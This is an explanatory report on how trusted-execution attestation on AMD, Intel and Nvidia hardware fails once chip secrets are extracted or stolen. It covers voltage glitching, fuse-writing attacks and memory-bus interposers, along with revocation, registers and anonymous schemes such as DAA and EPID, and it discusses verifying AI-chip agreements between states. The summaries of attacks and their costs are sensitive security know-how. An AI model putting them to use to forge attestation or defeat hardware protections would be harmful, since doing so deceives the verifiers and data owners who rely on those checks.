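Intel's and AMD's recovery schemes rely on attackers being unable to read the root secret in a chip's fuses. Anyone who reads it can compute every attestation key the chip will ever use, and the manufacturer has no easy way to give the chip a different secret. Researchers extracted such secrets from AMD processors in 2021, 2023 and 2026.

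### Voltage glitching on three generations

A processor makes errors if its supply voltage drops too far, even for a moment. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* describes how a team in Berlin used a brief, well-timed drop to make AMD's secure processor run the team's own firmware. The attack worked on one processor from each of the three generations that then supported memory encryption: Naples, Rome and Milan. It required physical access to the motherboard and about $42 of equipment. The team prepared its Milan machine in under four hours. After that, an attack took about 47 minutes on average, and under 15 minutes on Naples.

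The team extracted the older, unversioned type of endorsement key, which AMD cannot revoke, from all three processors. On Milan, the first generation with version-bound keys, the team also obtained the secret at the top of the hash chain, which let it compute a valid key for every combination of firmware versions. As proof, it signed the title of its paper with the stolen keys, so anyone could check the signatures against the public keys on AMD's server.

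A dishonest employee of a cloud company could use the attack to install altered firmware on the server that hosts a victim's virtual machine, and that firmware would decrypt the virtual machine's memory. The server would still pass attestation, because the fingerprint in the report covers the customer's software but not the secure processor's firmware. The employee could also buy a processor of the same generation, extract its keys at home, and use them to attack servers that nobody had tampered with.

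The attack does not depend on a bug, so a firmware update cannot stop it. The Berlin team suggested that future chips could detect sudden voltage drops or repeat their security checks. But it warned that a detector might miss some drops and that electromagnetic pulses can cause similar errors.

### Firmware TPMs

In many personal computers, the TPM is a program running on a security processor inside the main processor, rather than a separate chip. In *faulTPM*, Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023) used voltage glitching to break such TPMs on AMD's Ryzen processors. The attack took two to three hours of physical access and $195 of equipment, more than half of it for probes that made soldering unnecessary. They confirmed it on three processors from the Zen 2 and Zen 3 generations, one of them in a Lenovo laptop.

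The attack yielded a secret unique to the chip, from which the TPM derives the keys that encrypt its stored data. That data is in the motherboard's flash memory. An attacker who has the secret and a copy of the flash memory can therefore read everything the TPM stores, including private keys, and can read whatever the owner adds later by copying the memory again. Clearing the TPM and generating new keys, which was the remedy for ROCA, would not work here for long, because the TPM would protect the new keys with the same secret.

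Jacob and colleagues consider AMD's older Zen 1 and Zen+ processors even more vulnerable. The start-up code in these processors has a flaw that lets an attacker run code without glitching, and AMD cannot change the start-up code because it is read-only.

### Extraction by software alone

The attacks of 2021 and 2023 required someone to open the computer. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin obtained Milan's root secret without touching the machine. They tested the attack on Milan-series EPYC 7413 processors.

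The first attack, MilanLaunchy, runs the attacker's code on the secure processor and requires control of the server's software and flash memory. A second attack, BadFuse, then recovered the root secret. AMD had blocked the secure processor's firmware from reading the fuses that hold the secret but not from writing to them, and Shen and Qin found two ways to exploit this. Both methods permanently alter fuses, which voltage glitching does not need to do, so someone examining the chip might find traces.

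Raising the minimum firmware version does not stop an attacker who has the root secret. Suppose AMD fixes a flaw by releasing bootloader version 40, and verifiers begin to require that version. The attacker can hash the root secret 215 times and continue the derivation for the other components to get the new attestation key, and could have done so years before AMD wrote the firmware. AMD's server will supply a matching certificate because the chip is genuine and version 40 exists.

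AMD also offers cloud companies an attestation key that its servers send to the chip, instead of one the chip derives. Switching to this key would not help, because the chip receives it through a channel that depends on the version-bound key. Shen and Qin therefore conclude it is only as secure as the root secret.

### AMD's reply

Shen and Qin reported BadFuse to AMD in April 2026. Three weeks later, AMD replied that its internal expert did not believe any action was necessary, since an attacker would first have to use MilanLaunchy, which exploits a flaw AMD had already disclosed.

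Shen and Qin quote this reply without comment, but the findings in their paper counter it. AMD's 2021 update limited what an attacker could get from MilanLaunchy alone but did not stop it from working. BadFuse starts from the old firmware and yields the keys for every version.

The researchers have the better argument. AMD is right that BadFuse depends on an earlier attack, but anyone who controls a Milan server can carry out that attack.

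AMD's May 2026 bulletin calls MilanLaunchy a "legacy attack", and its August bulletin credits Shen with reporting the flaw that required physical access. Neither mentions the root secret, so a customer who read only these bulletins would conclude that an updated Milan server was safe. Asad and colleagues, however, cite the extraction as evidence that a manufacturer's root of trust can be compromised in practice.

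### The Intel fuse keys

In August 2024, Mark Ermolov extracted two root secrets, the provisioning key and the seal key, from an Intel processor because Intel's microcode failed to clear them properly. Both were still encrypted. Lauverjat explains that the global wrapping key, which decrypts them, is part of the processor's circuitry, and that Ermolov and Intel agree he did not obtain it.

People disagree about how much the extraction matters. Lauverjat calls it a weakness with no practical effect and recommends no action. The only affected processors that support SGX are the Gemini Lake and Gemini Lake Refresh lines, which Intel has discontinued. Lauverjat's employer has built products on SGX and so had a reason to reassure customers, but Lauverjat also concedes that the damage is permanent. An update can prevent further extraction but cannot restore the secrecy of what has already been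 copied.

The security of those chips now depends on the wrapping key, which is identical in every chip made from the same manufacturing mask. An attacker who recovered it from one chip could decrypt the root secrets copied from any of the others. Lauverjat expects that reading the key from the circuitry would cost far more than reading fuses, but thinks a software flaw might expose it. MilanLaunchy exploited a similar weakness in AMD's Milan processors, which all share a decryption key, so extracting it from one chip was enough to attack the rest.

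Doing nothing is reasonable for a company with a few old Intel machines and no powerful enemies. A state checking a rival's chips should be more cautious, because the rival could copy the encrypted secrets now and spend years looking for the wrapping key.

### Blocking one chip or a whole generation

A thief with one Milan chip's root secret can impersonate only that chip, because AMD certifies each chip's keys separately. A verifier can therefore reject every false report the thief makes with that secret, including those for future firmware, by blocking the chip's hardware identifier and refusing certificates that omit it. Blocking the chip takes only one machine out of attested work, but the verifier's operator has to know which chip's secret the thief copied and assume that the thief has no others.

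That assumption becomes less likely to hold as the number of accepted chips grows. If each chip independently has a probability q of having had its secret copied, the chance that at least one of n chips has is 1 − (1 − q)^n. The table uses q = 0.001 for illustration only.

| Milan chips the verifier accepts | Chance that someone has copied at least one secret |
|---|---|
| 20 | 2% |
| 100 | 10% |
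| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% |

A bank may accept this risk if it trusts just 20 servers whose history it knows, but a service that trusts any genuine Milan processor should assume that forgers can pass its checks, because they need a copied secret from only one such processor.

Such a service can reject the whole generation. AMD uses a different root key for each generation, so a verifier can stop trusting Milan's root key and keep trusting the others. This works even if thieves have copied every Milan secret. Honest owners' processors will still run, but they can no longer prove anything to that verifier. Lauverjat says Intel could do the same for its customers by revoking the affected processors, and advises services that still use those processors to move to other hardware before blocking them.

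Under an AI agreement, rejecting attestations from a generation of chips would also mean that the inspecting state could no longer use attestation to monitor them, though the state that owns them could still use their full computing power. The inspecting state would then have to monitor the chips another way or insist that their owner retire them.

### Keeping the chip under guard

Guarding a chip prevents new physical attacks, but owners who want this have to arrange it themselves. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no fix for attacks on the memory bus because SEV-SNP is not meant to resist physical attacks. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* states the same position on another attack that requires access to the motherboard.

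A guarded building is not enough to protect a Milan processor, because someone with remote control of the server could extract the processor's secret without entering the room. The guards would also have to control the server's management connection and flash memory, starting before anyone else could copy the secret. The Berlin team needed less than a working day with its Milan machine, so one unsupervised afternoon between the factory and the guarded building could be enough time to extract the secret.

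If someone copied the secret earlier, guarding the chip alone doesn't help, because the thief can sign false reports anywhere. A verifier could accept only reports that arrive over a cable from the guarded room, but it would then rely on the guards and the cable to identify the machine, and the chip's signature would add little.

A trusted team might be able to use the BadFuse flaw to give a chip a new secret once the chip is under guard. Shen and Qin found that the secure processor can still blow intact fuses in the region that holds the root secret. Blowing a random selection of them would change the secret and make earlier copies useless, and AMD could then certify the new keys. Nobody appears to have proposed or tested this. It would require AMD's cooperation, and if the chip were ever left unguarded, its owner could extract the new secret as easily as the old one.

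Rival states would probably have to guard the chips jointly, since neither would trust the other's word that nobody had tampered with them. Each would have to let the other's staff stay near its computers for years. That may be acceptable for a few machines that check the rest, but states turned to attestation partly to avoid foreign inspectors in their data centres. These sources do not discuss treaties, so the comparison is an inference.

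### Adding a second root of trust

A verifier could require a second signature from a separate security chip on the same motherboard, preferably one from a different manufacturer. Someone who had copied the processor's root secret would then need the other chip's key as well. This is the only option that keeps the processor in attested use even if its secret has already been copied, and it works only if nobody has copied the second chip's key too. The owner has to buy and fit a chip for every server, and the verifier has to maintain a second set of certificates and revocation lists.

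In disk-encryption tests by Jacob and colleagues, a PIN did not always protect the disk after the TPM was broken. Microsoft's BitLocker can require a PIN as well as the TPM, and with the TPM broken, the disk was still as secure as the PIN alone. A long PIN therefore protected it, but a short one became nearly worthless because the attacker no longer faced the TPM's limit on guesses. The Linux tool systemd-cryptenroll also asked for a PIN, but breaking the TPM left the disk with no protection, apparently because only the TPM enforced the PIN.

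A second root of trust therefore has to be independent of the first. AMD's key for cloud companies is not, because it reaches the chip through the version-bound key. A separate TPM has its own secret, but it usually gets its information about what the computer is running from firmware on the main processor. It can show that a report came from a particular motherboard, which would stop someone using the chip's stolen secret from elsewhere. It would be less useful against the machine's owner, who could leave the TPM in place and send it false information.

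A better design might put the second chip between the processor and its flash memory, so that it could stop old firmware from loading. That would block the software route to Milan's root secret, but not voltage glitching. It would work only if the chip were in place before the owner could run the attack and the owner could not bypass it.

### Replacing the chip

Replacement is the most expensive option. Milan's successors use a different socket and a different type of memory, so the owner has to buy new motherboards and memory as well as processors.

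The buyer also has to assume that the new processors are sound. Shen and Qin found that AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors check decrypted firmware in a way that prevents MilanLaunchy. They demonstrated BadFuse only on Milan, so it is uncertain whether later chips protect their fuses against writing. If those chips don't, another way of running code on the secure processor could expose their root secrets too. The flaw in AMD's August bulletin allowed attackers to run such code on several later series, but only with physical access and before the fix.

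An attacker may not need the root secret. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack that interferes with the connections inside an AMD processor while the processor sets up its memory protections. A malicious operator can then read a protected virtual machine's memory or forge valid attestation reports. Moving to a chip with a safer root secret would not by itself prevent such attacks.

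Anyone who has copied a processor's secret can still produce valid signatures after the chip is removed from its server and scrapped, and AMD's certificates for the chip may remain valid for years. Owners who replace their Milan processors should therefore give verifiers the old hardware identifiers to block. States could destroy the old chips in front of each other's inspectors, which would stop anyone from using them for computing, but each side would still have to block the identifiers in case the other had kept copies of the secrets.

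## How is a single stolen key found and revoked?

In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks on the memory bus, the wiring between a processor and its memory. Two of them exposed the attestation keys of individual Intel servers but not the processors' root secrets, so Intel could respond to a theft by revoking one machine's certificate, if it knew which machine the key came from.

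### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

All three attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot, so the attacker needs physical access to the server.

| Attack | Published | Memory type | Cost of equipment | What it yielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | DDR4 | under $1,000 | An SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | DDR4 | about $50 | Access to memory that SGX and SEV-SNP protect |
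| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | under $1,000 | The key that certifies a machine's SGX and TDX attestation keys |

Server processors with a TEE encrypt the data they write to memory, but the same data written to the same address always produces the same encrypted text. Someone watching the memory bus can recognise repeated values and may be able to work out a secret from them. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, calls this deterministic encryption a major root cause of both TEE.fail and Battering RAM. SGX on personal computers varied the encryption with every write. According to Chuang and colleagues, who developed TEE.fail, the server version dropped this variation so that it could encrypt a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

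WireTap and TEE.fail only read the traffic. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that an attacker can build the WireTap device from second-hand electronics, whereas earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. Battering RAM's interposer also interferes with the traffic. The Hacker News (2025) reports that it behaves normally while the server starts, then redirects protected addresses at the flip of a switch. Intel and AMD had released software fixes for an earlier attack by the same team, but KU Leuven, where some of the team work, said the underlying hardware remained exposed.

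TEE.fail did the most damage to attestation. Chuang and colleagues took the provisioning certification key, which certifies a machine's attestation keys, from a fully updated machine. With it, they could certify their own attestation keys, and Intel's checks rated the resulting reports "UpToDate". SGX and TDX rely on the same certification key, so the theft defeated attestation for both.

On AMD's newest servers, the team extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine, but not the processor's attestation key. Sakurai notes that SGX and TDX hold their attestation keys in main memory, where an interposer can reach them. Revocation does not stop the AMD attack because the server's owner does not need to forge a report. The owner can read secrets from the virtual machine even though the server's report about it is genuine.

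### Borrowed reports from Nvidia chips

Chuang and colleagues also got past the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips without stealing an Nvidia key. An Nvidia chip can sign a report that it is genuine and has its protections switched on, but the customer relies on the processor's report to know that the chip is attached to the computer doing the work. That report identifies the program in the virtual machine, and the customer trusts that program to pass on the report from the chip it is actually using.

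An attacker who can forge the processor's report can run any program, including one that relays a report from an Nvidia chip in someone else's computer. The researchers did this, and their workloads passed Nvidia's attestation while running with no TEE protection. Nvidia could not have fixed this by revoking one of its own keys, because the stolen key was Intel's.

Much of the work restricted by an AI agreement would run on chips like Nvidia's. A state with one stolen Intel key could keep a few compliant machines to supply genuine Nvidia reports, and present them as coming from machines doing something else.

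### Revoking the key behind the bot

The researchers announced TEE.fail on 28 October 2025 and ran a public bot that produced false reports with a stolen key. An Intel report normally comes with the certificate for the machine's certification key, so one report from the bot was enough to identify the certificate Intel had to revoke. Revoking it would also block every attestation key the thief had certified with that certification key.

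Intel added the certificate to its revocation list and asked verifiers to use a copy dated after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November, twelve days after the announcement. The bot's own checking tool, which still had an old copy of the list, kept accepting the false reports.

Ordinary verifiers could have had the same problem. Intel does not allow production systems to request its data for every check, so they have to use a stored copy, which can be up to 30 days old. A verifier that fetched the list on the morning of 9 November could have followed Intel's rules and still accepted the bot's reports until 9 December, six weeks after the announcement.

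An attacker could also exploit this delay. Intel signs each revocation list, and the signature on an old list remains valid until the list expires. If a verifier accepts its list from the machine it is checking, the machine's owner can supply one from before the revocation. The verifier can avoid this by fetching the list itself and, after a notice like Intel's, rejecting any list issued before the time the notice gives. Parties to an AI agreement could require a new list every day, but then an issuer outage of more than a day would stop all verification.

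### Thefts that nobody reports

Intel could revoke the bot's key because the researchers who stole it wanted the public to know. A criminal would keep the theft secret, and might need only one false attestation report to obtain a company's data. The machine the key came from would keep working normally, so its owner would have no reason to suspect anything.

The theft may also have happened before the owner bought the machine. In a question on Intel's support forum, *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, Elod points out that someone could steal the key months or years before the processor is installed, for instance if it is second-hand, and use the key later. Inspecting the server on arrival would not reveal the theft, because the thief would have removed the interposer.

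Physical attacks at least involve people who might talk. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, an attacker would have to get equipment past a large cloud company's guards and biometric checks, fit it to a working server, and retrieve the data. The post puts the time for the TEE.fail attack at about 15 minutes, while a news article about the attack put it at three. A state attacking its own chips would have the guards' cooperation and as much time as it wanted.

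### Can the machine be used again?

Elod asked Intel which recovery procedures it supported after a certification key leaked, how long they took, and whether locking the server away after an inspection would make it trustworthy. No one on the forum replied.

Intel has since published a partial answer. Its setup guide describes an "SGX Factory Reset", which makes a server's processors establish new shared keys. The owner must then re-register the server with Intel to get a new certificate. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft standard by three Intel employees, recommends a reset whenever a server changes owner.

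These documents suggest that a buyer worried about earlier tampering could put the server under guard, reset it, and then register it. A thief with the old key would not have the new one. But the old certificate would remain valid until it expired or Intel revoked it, so the thief could still deceive verifiers that accepted any genuine Intel machine. The owner would have to ask Intel to revoke the old certificate without being able to prove a theft.

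A reset might not help once Intel has revoked the machine, because Intel checks for revocation when a server registers and might refuse to issue a new certificate. Neither the setup guide nor the draft describes a reset as a remedy for a leaked key, and Elod's question about timing is still unanswered.

### Are physical attacks out of scope?

Neither AMD nor Intel treats these attacks as flaws it has to fix. AMD considers physical attacks, including TEE.fail and Battering RAM, out of scope, and Intel took the same view in its response to Chuang and colleagues.

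Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, replied that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Chuang and colleagues, whose criticism is narrower, accept that the manufacturers designed server TEEs for data centres whose operators provide physical security, but point out that many applications use TEEs precisely to avoid trusting the operator.

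The manufacturers have a reasonable case. A processor can't easily protect a whole server from someone who can take it apart, and AMD had published the limits of SEV-SNP before these attacks. Intel's position is harder to reconcile with its earlier description of TDX. Intel wrote in a white paper that TDX strengthened defences against "limited forms" of physical attack on memory, such as capturing and aliasing memory contents. Capturing is close to what TEE.fail does, and Battering RAM relies on aliasing, in which two addresses lead to the same place in memory. Intel did exclude replay, in which an attacker restores old memory contents. Still, a customer who read the paper could have expected more protection than Intel now promises.

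The dispute affects recovery because manufacturers raise security version numbers only for flaws they intend to fix. A server vulnerable to TEE.fail can keep the status "UpToDate" as long as its owner installs the other updates. No minimum version will exclude it, so verifiers have to find the stolen keys one by one or decide for themselves which machines to trust.

### Looking for signs of a stolen key

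Under Intel's current certificates, a thief's reports show the same identity as the genuine server's. If two verifiers receive reports with that identity from different cities within an hour, someone has probably copied the key. The verifiers would have to compare records to notice, and the comparison would be unreliable because an attestation report does not give the machine's location and a thief can route traffic through a computer near the real server.

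This method works best against a thief who signs often while the genuine machine is in use. It would rarely catch someone who signed one report a month, and an owner who stole the key from its own server could stop attesting from that server. A state that cheated on an AI agreement could also make its false reports add up to a plausible amount of permitted work, so checking the totals would not reveal the cheating.

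Verifiers could also set traps, although this is an inference from how attestation works, as the research on these attacks does not discuss them. If criminals sold forged reports, Intel could pose as a customer, buy one, and revoke the certificate that came with it. A company could send attested machines fake passwords that it had given to nobody else, then watch for anyone trying to use them.

Suppose a thief diverts a fraction f of a service's requests to a fake machine and visibly misuses a fraction d of the secrets it receives. If each decoy is independent, the chance that at least one of n decoys exposes the thief is

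1 − (1 − f × d)^n

If f is 1% and d is 10%, a hundred decoys have about a 10% chance of detecting the theft, and a thousand have about a 63% chance. They would not detect a thief who copied data but never visibly used it. Decoy passwords would also be of little use under an AI agreement, because the cheating state would be sending false statements about its own work and would not need to steal the inspector's secrets.

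### Registers of known machines

A verifier that accepts only machines on a list can reject many forged reports without detecting that a key was stolen. If someone buys a server, extracts its key and uses it to forge reports, the reports will fail the check because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to a machine that isn't listed.

In Sakurai's design, the organisation that runs a server signs a certificate for the processor's unique identifier. The verifier carries out ordinary attestation, then checks that the identifier in the attestation matches the one in the certificate. This added about five milliseconds in tests on Intel machines. If the organisation suspects a theft, it can revoke its own certificate without waiting for the manufacturer. It still has to get its revocation list to verifiers, so stale copies remain a problem.

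Intel's version, the Platform Ownership Endorsement, works in a similar way but covers only SGX and TDX. *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a forum announcement by Benny_Intel, introduced a first tool that could extract the identifiers, and by July 2026 Intel also had tools to sign and check endorsements. The draft by Bronk and colleagues provides no way to revoke a single endorsement. Instead, an owner can let the endorsement expire or reset the server, which gives the server a new identifier. Intel's tool makes endorsements valid for five years by default, although the draft advises owners to keep the period short.

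Both schemes are secure only if nobody copied the key before the machine joined the list. Otherwise, the thief could sign reports with an identifier that the owner later endorsed. Sakurai excludes such supply-chain attacks from the design and suggests a factory reset at installation.

A verifier may also want evidence of where a machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes how to tie a TEE's report to a TPM in a known data centre. The main threat it considers is an operator who runs the virtual machine elsewhere and relays the TPM's answers from an honest machine. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of organisations that use TEEs, instead keeps a shared register of processors and their locations. According to Sakurai, adding a machine requires a majority vote and evidence that takes effort to gather, such as a visit by members. The Ritual employee found that only the visits were in use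 and that checking every processor in person would not scale.

Rival states might still prefer a shared register, because neither would have to accept the other's signature as proof of where a chip was. But an inspection shows only that the chip was there that day. The owner could have copied the key beforehand, or could open the server after the inspectors leave.

Most blockchain networks that had let anyone with a valid attestation report join have stopped doing so. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* found that every network that published a response to the attacks either already had additional admission controls or added them.

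*Attestable Audit* (2026) recommends that a neutral third party host the attesting machine, so that no party with a reason to cheat has physical access to it. It suggests cloud companies because they guard their buildings closely and often keep the locations secret. Under an AI agreement, a third country might host the few machines that check the others' results. But states would be much less willing to move their main AI data centres abroad, so most of the chips would stay with the owners who had the strongest reason to extract their keys.

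## How can a key be revoked when its signatures are anonymous?

Intel could revoke the key behind the TEE.fail bot because the bot's reports came with a certificate that belonged to one machine. Some attestation schemes deliberately leave anything that identifies the machine out of their reports. The verifier can confirm that a genuine chip signed the report but not which chip, so it has no serial number to put on a revocation list.

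The designers of these schemes wanted to protect computer owners. If a chip shows every website the same certificate, the websites can compare records and track its owner. Intel's *An update on 3rd Party Attestation* says SGX began with an anonymous scheme to protect users' privacy. A state that had joined an AI agreement might instead want anonymity to hide how many AI chips it has and where it keeps them.

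### From one shared key to DAA

The simplest way to make chips indistinguishable is to put the same private key in all of them. Camenisch rejects this in *Better Privacy for Trusted Computing Platforms* because, once someone extracts the key from one chip and publishes it, verifiers can no longer tell real chips from fakes.

The Trusted Computing Group, which writes the TPM specifications, first tried an intermediary called a privacy certification authority. A TPM proved its identity to the authority and received a certificate for a new attestation key, which it then showed to the verifier. The authority could refuse a TPM whose key had leaked, or one that asked for suspiciously many certificates. But it had to be online for every transaction, yet as secure as an issuer that normally works offline. A verifier that obtained its records could identify every TPM. Camenisch adds that it was unclear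 who would want to run such a service.

Direct anonymous attestation (DAA), which Camenisch and two colleagues published in 2004, needs no go-between. The issuer publishes one public key for a group of chips, and each chip has its own private key. Part of that private key is a secret number, f, which the chip chooses and the issuer signs without seeing. To attest, the chip gives the verifier a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the chip has a secret signed by the issuer and reveals nothing else.

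With only that proof, nobody could ever revoke a chip. Each signature therefore also contains a base, B, and a tag, K, where

K = B^f

The chip calculates the tag in a mathematical group where nobody can feasibly work out f from B and K. It also proves that the f in the tag is the one the issuer signed, so a thief can't substitute another number.

Intel's Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID) keeps this structure and adds more ways to revoke a key. Brickell and Li introduced it in *Enhanced Privacy ID* (2007), and it became the original attestation scheme for SGX. According to Intel's *A Cost-Effective Foundation for End-to-End IoT Security*, the company has issued more than 2.5 billion EPID credentials since 2008.

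### A small example

The arithmetic is easier to follow modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 23. The powers of 4 take 11 different values before repeating, so there are only 11 possible secrets.

A chip with f = 3 that uses the base 4 calculates 4^3 = 64, which leaves a remainder of 18. Its signature contains B = 4 and the tag K = 18. A chip with f = 5 calculates 4^5 = 1,024 and gets K = 12.

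Anyone could find these secrets by trying all 11 possibilities, but real parameters are much larger. *Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing for Hardware Authentication and Attestation*, which Brickell and Li published in 2010, describes a version of EPID with about 10^77 possible secrets at its higher security level.

To stay anonymous, a chip also picks a new random base for every signature. With the base 9, the chip with f = 3 gets a tag of 16 and the chip with f = 5 gets a tag of 8. At realistic sizes, someone who did not know f could not tell that the pairs (4, 18) and (9, 16) came from the same chip.

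### Revoking a secret that has leaked

If a thief publishes the secret f = 3, the revocation manager, who may also be the issuer, adds 3 to a list of leaked secrets. A verifier that receives a signature with the base 9 raises 9 to the power of each secret on the list. Since 9^3 gives 16, the verifier rejects a signature with the tag 16 and accepts one with the tag 8. The chip does no extra work, and the test works for any base.

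This list doesn't need an authority to vouch for it. Camenisch points out that a published private key includes the issuer's signature on f, so anyone can check that the key is real before blocking it.

The test also works on old signatures, so once f is public, anyone who has kept them can pick out the ones that chip made. Brickell and Li say they intended this as a penalty for the revoked device. The penalty seems misdirected, because the person who loses their privacy may be an honest owner whose key someone stole.

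The larger problem is that the revocation manager needs to know the chip's secret, f, so a thief who keeps f private can go on using it. Under DAA with random bases, nobody can revoke such a key even if the issuer finds out which chip it came from, because the issuer never learned that chip's f.

### Fixed bases

As a partial remedy, DAA lets the verifier choose the base, usually by calculating it from the verifier's name. The chip with f = 3 then produces the tag 18 every time it signs for a verifier whose base is 4. The tag works as a pseudonym, and the verifier can block it without knowing the secret behind it. The verifier can also count how often each tag appears. A tag that appears thousands of times a day probably belongs to a copied key in use on many machines.

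Such a block works only for that verifier. Another verifier uses a different base and sees a different tag for the same chip, so the first verifier can't tell it which tag to reject. Brickell and Li also report that privacy advocates disliked fixed bases because a fixed base lets a verifier link an honest user's visits.

The verifier can limit this linking by changing its base regularly. If it uses a new base each day, it can link only signatures made on the same day. Camenisch describes this as a range between full identification and full anonymity, and lets each application choose where to sit within it.

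Camenisch also proposed a way to count a chip's requests without building a profile of its owner. The chip first shows its pseudonym to whoever does the counting. If it has not made too many requests, it receives a certificate that it can use once, with one verifier. When the chip presents the certificate, nobody can match it to the earlier request, even if the verifier did the counting. This limits how much a thief can use a stolen key, but it doesn't reveal which key the thief stole.

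### Revoking a secret from a signature

EPID's main addition is a way to revoke a key for all verifiers when the only evidence is a suspicious signature. Brickell and Li give the example of a server that sends each genuine device its own key for playing protected films. An attacker with a stolen EPID key obtains a film key and builds it into a program that copies films. Investigators who find the program can extract the film key and look up the EPID signature used to obtain it. They never see the stolen EPID key, but they can put the signature's base and tag on a list. Each time a chip in the group signs after that, it must prove that its secret did not produce any pair on the list.

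In the small example, the list contains the pair (4, 18), and the honest chip with f = 5 has to show that it did not make that pair. It could reveal that 4^5 gives 12, not 18. But it would reveal the same 12 every time it was tested against this entry, and verifiers could use that number to link its signatures.

In the 2007 version of EPID, the chip avoids this by disguising the listed pair. It picks a random number and raises both the base and the tag to that power. It then raises the disguised base to the power of its own secret and compares the result with the disguised tag. The two match only if the chip's secret produced the listed pair.

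| Signer | x | Disguised base | Disguised tag | Disguised base to the power f | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest chip, f = 5 | 2 | 16 | 2 | 6 | No match, so accepted |
| Honest chip, f = 5 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 16 | No match, so accepted |
| Revoked key, f = 3 | 2 | 16 | 2 | 2 | Match, so rejected |

The honest chip sends different numbers each time, so the verifier can't link its signatures. The chip also proves in zero knowledge that it used the same x for both numbers and the same f as in the rest of its signature. Otherwise a thief could pass by using a made-up secret for this step.

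Under EPID, the revocation manager can block a key without learning its secret or which chip it came from. Many other anonymous signature schemes let an authority identify the signer of any signature, which makes revocation easier. Brickell and Li rejected this approach because the authority could trace people without their knowledge. With EPID, owners can check whether their chip is on the revocation list.

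The 2007 design has another list for cases where the issuer knows which chip to revoke. When a chip joins the group, it gives the issuer a tag made with the issuer's own base. The issuer can later publish that tag, and signers must prove that their secret did not produce it. This lets the issuer act after it has issued a key, which it could not do in DAA.

Whoever writes the list of signatures can misuse it to find out whether a chip made a particular earlier signature, by adding that signature to the list and seeing whether the chip now fails the test. The formal guarantee of anonymity does not cover this, because it applies only to chips that are not on the list. In the 2007 design, a chip accepts only lists signed by the revocation manager, so ordinary verifiers cannot do this, but the manager still can.

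### Revoking the whole group

The issuer can also reject every signature made under a group's public key and have the honest chips join a new group. This works even if nobody knows how many secrets have leaked. In *Lattice EPID with Efficient Revocation*, Jeudy and Sanders (2026) compare this approach to restarting the whole system and consider it justified after a major breach but not for routine revocations.

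Intel's verification service for SGX used all of these methods except the separate issuer's list. It showed customers whether Intel had revoked a report's signing key directly, through a signature, or along with its whole group. A group that only lacked a security update counted as out of date, not revoked.

A chip is not anonymous when it joins a new group, because the issuer has to know that the chip is genuine. Swami (2017), in *Intel SGX Remote Attestation is not sufficient*, found that an SGX processor identified itself to Intel at this stage with a permanent identifier derived from its provisioning key. This prevents an attacker who has copied only the attestation key, as in Foreshadow, from joining.

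### The costs of anonymous revocation

A list of signatures makes every honest chip do more work. According to Brickell and Li, the chip needs four exponentiations, the most demanding step in the calculation, to make a basic signature. Each entry on the list adds three more for the chip and two for the verifier, so with 1,000 entries the chip would need 3,004. Proving all the entries together reduces the extra work to two exponentiations per entry for the chip and one for the verifier. By contrast, each entry on the list of leaked secrets adds one exponentiation for the verifier and no work for the chip.

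The chip also needs the latest list before it signs. If Intel had updated the list in the meantime, its service reported a mismatch and the customer had to ask for a new attestation report. A verifier cannot test an old signature against entries added later, although it can when a secret leaks.

Brickell and Li accepted these costs because they expected revocation to be rare. They reasoned that if the hardware protected its key well, a thief would have to attack each chip physically. Foreshadow and SGAxe later extracted EPID keys using only software, so that assumption did not hold for SGX.

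Swami describes another way the list can grow. One listed signature is enough to block a stolen key from then on. But a thief may sign thousands of false reports before anyone notices. The revocation manager can't tell whether they came from one key or thousands, so to be safe it has to list all their signatures.

None of these methods works if the stolen secret never becomes public and no signature arouses suspicion. The revocation manager then has nothing to list, and the key stays usable until the issuer retires the whole group. Random bases make such a theft more useful to the thief because one stolen key can serve any number of fake machines, and each report appears to come from a different chip.

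### Why Intel abandoned EPID

Intel shut down its EPID attestation service for SGX on 2 April 2025. Intel said that many of the products that relied on the service were no longer supported, and that newer products used only its certificate-based scheme.

Intel had already left EPID out of its main line of server processors, starting with the third generation of Xeon Scalable. Intel wrote in 2022 that it did so mainly because data-centre customers preferred certificates, which gave them more control and made them less dependent on Intel's systems. Only Intel could check an EPID report, because the processor encrypted each signature so that only Intel's service could read it. Swami warned that Intel could lie about the result, by choice or under compulsion, and customers would have no way to check.

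Intel chose to encrypt the signatures, though EPID did not require it, since anyone with the group public key can verify an ordinary EPID signature. Anonymity also suited data centres poorly, because a company that rents out servers usually wants to know which of its machines has failed attestation. Among its reasons for offering an alternative, Intel lists environments whose requirements conflict with EPID's privacy, but it does not mention difficulty with revocation.

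Swami also doubted that SGX signatures had ever been anonymous. One objection was that every base included an identifier for the service requesting the report. That identifier reveals which service a chip is dealing with, but it doesn't by itself identify the chip. A more serious objection was that each processor sent Intel an encrypted backup of its EPID private key, and the encryption depended partly on the root seal key. Intel has said it does not keep that key, but Swami could not confirm how the factory generated it and advised assuming that Intel knew every processor's private key. If it did, Intel could have used the test for leaked secrets to trace any signature.

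### A version for quantum computers

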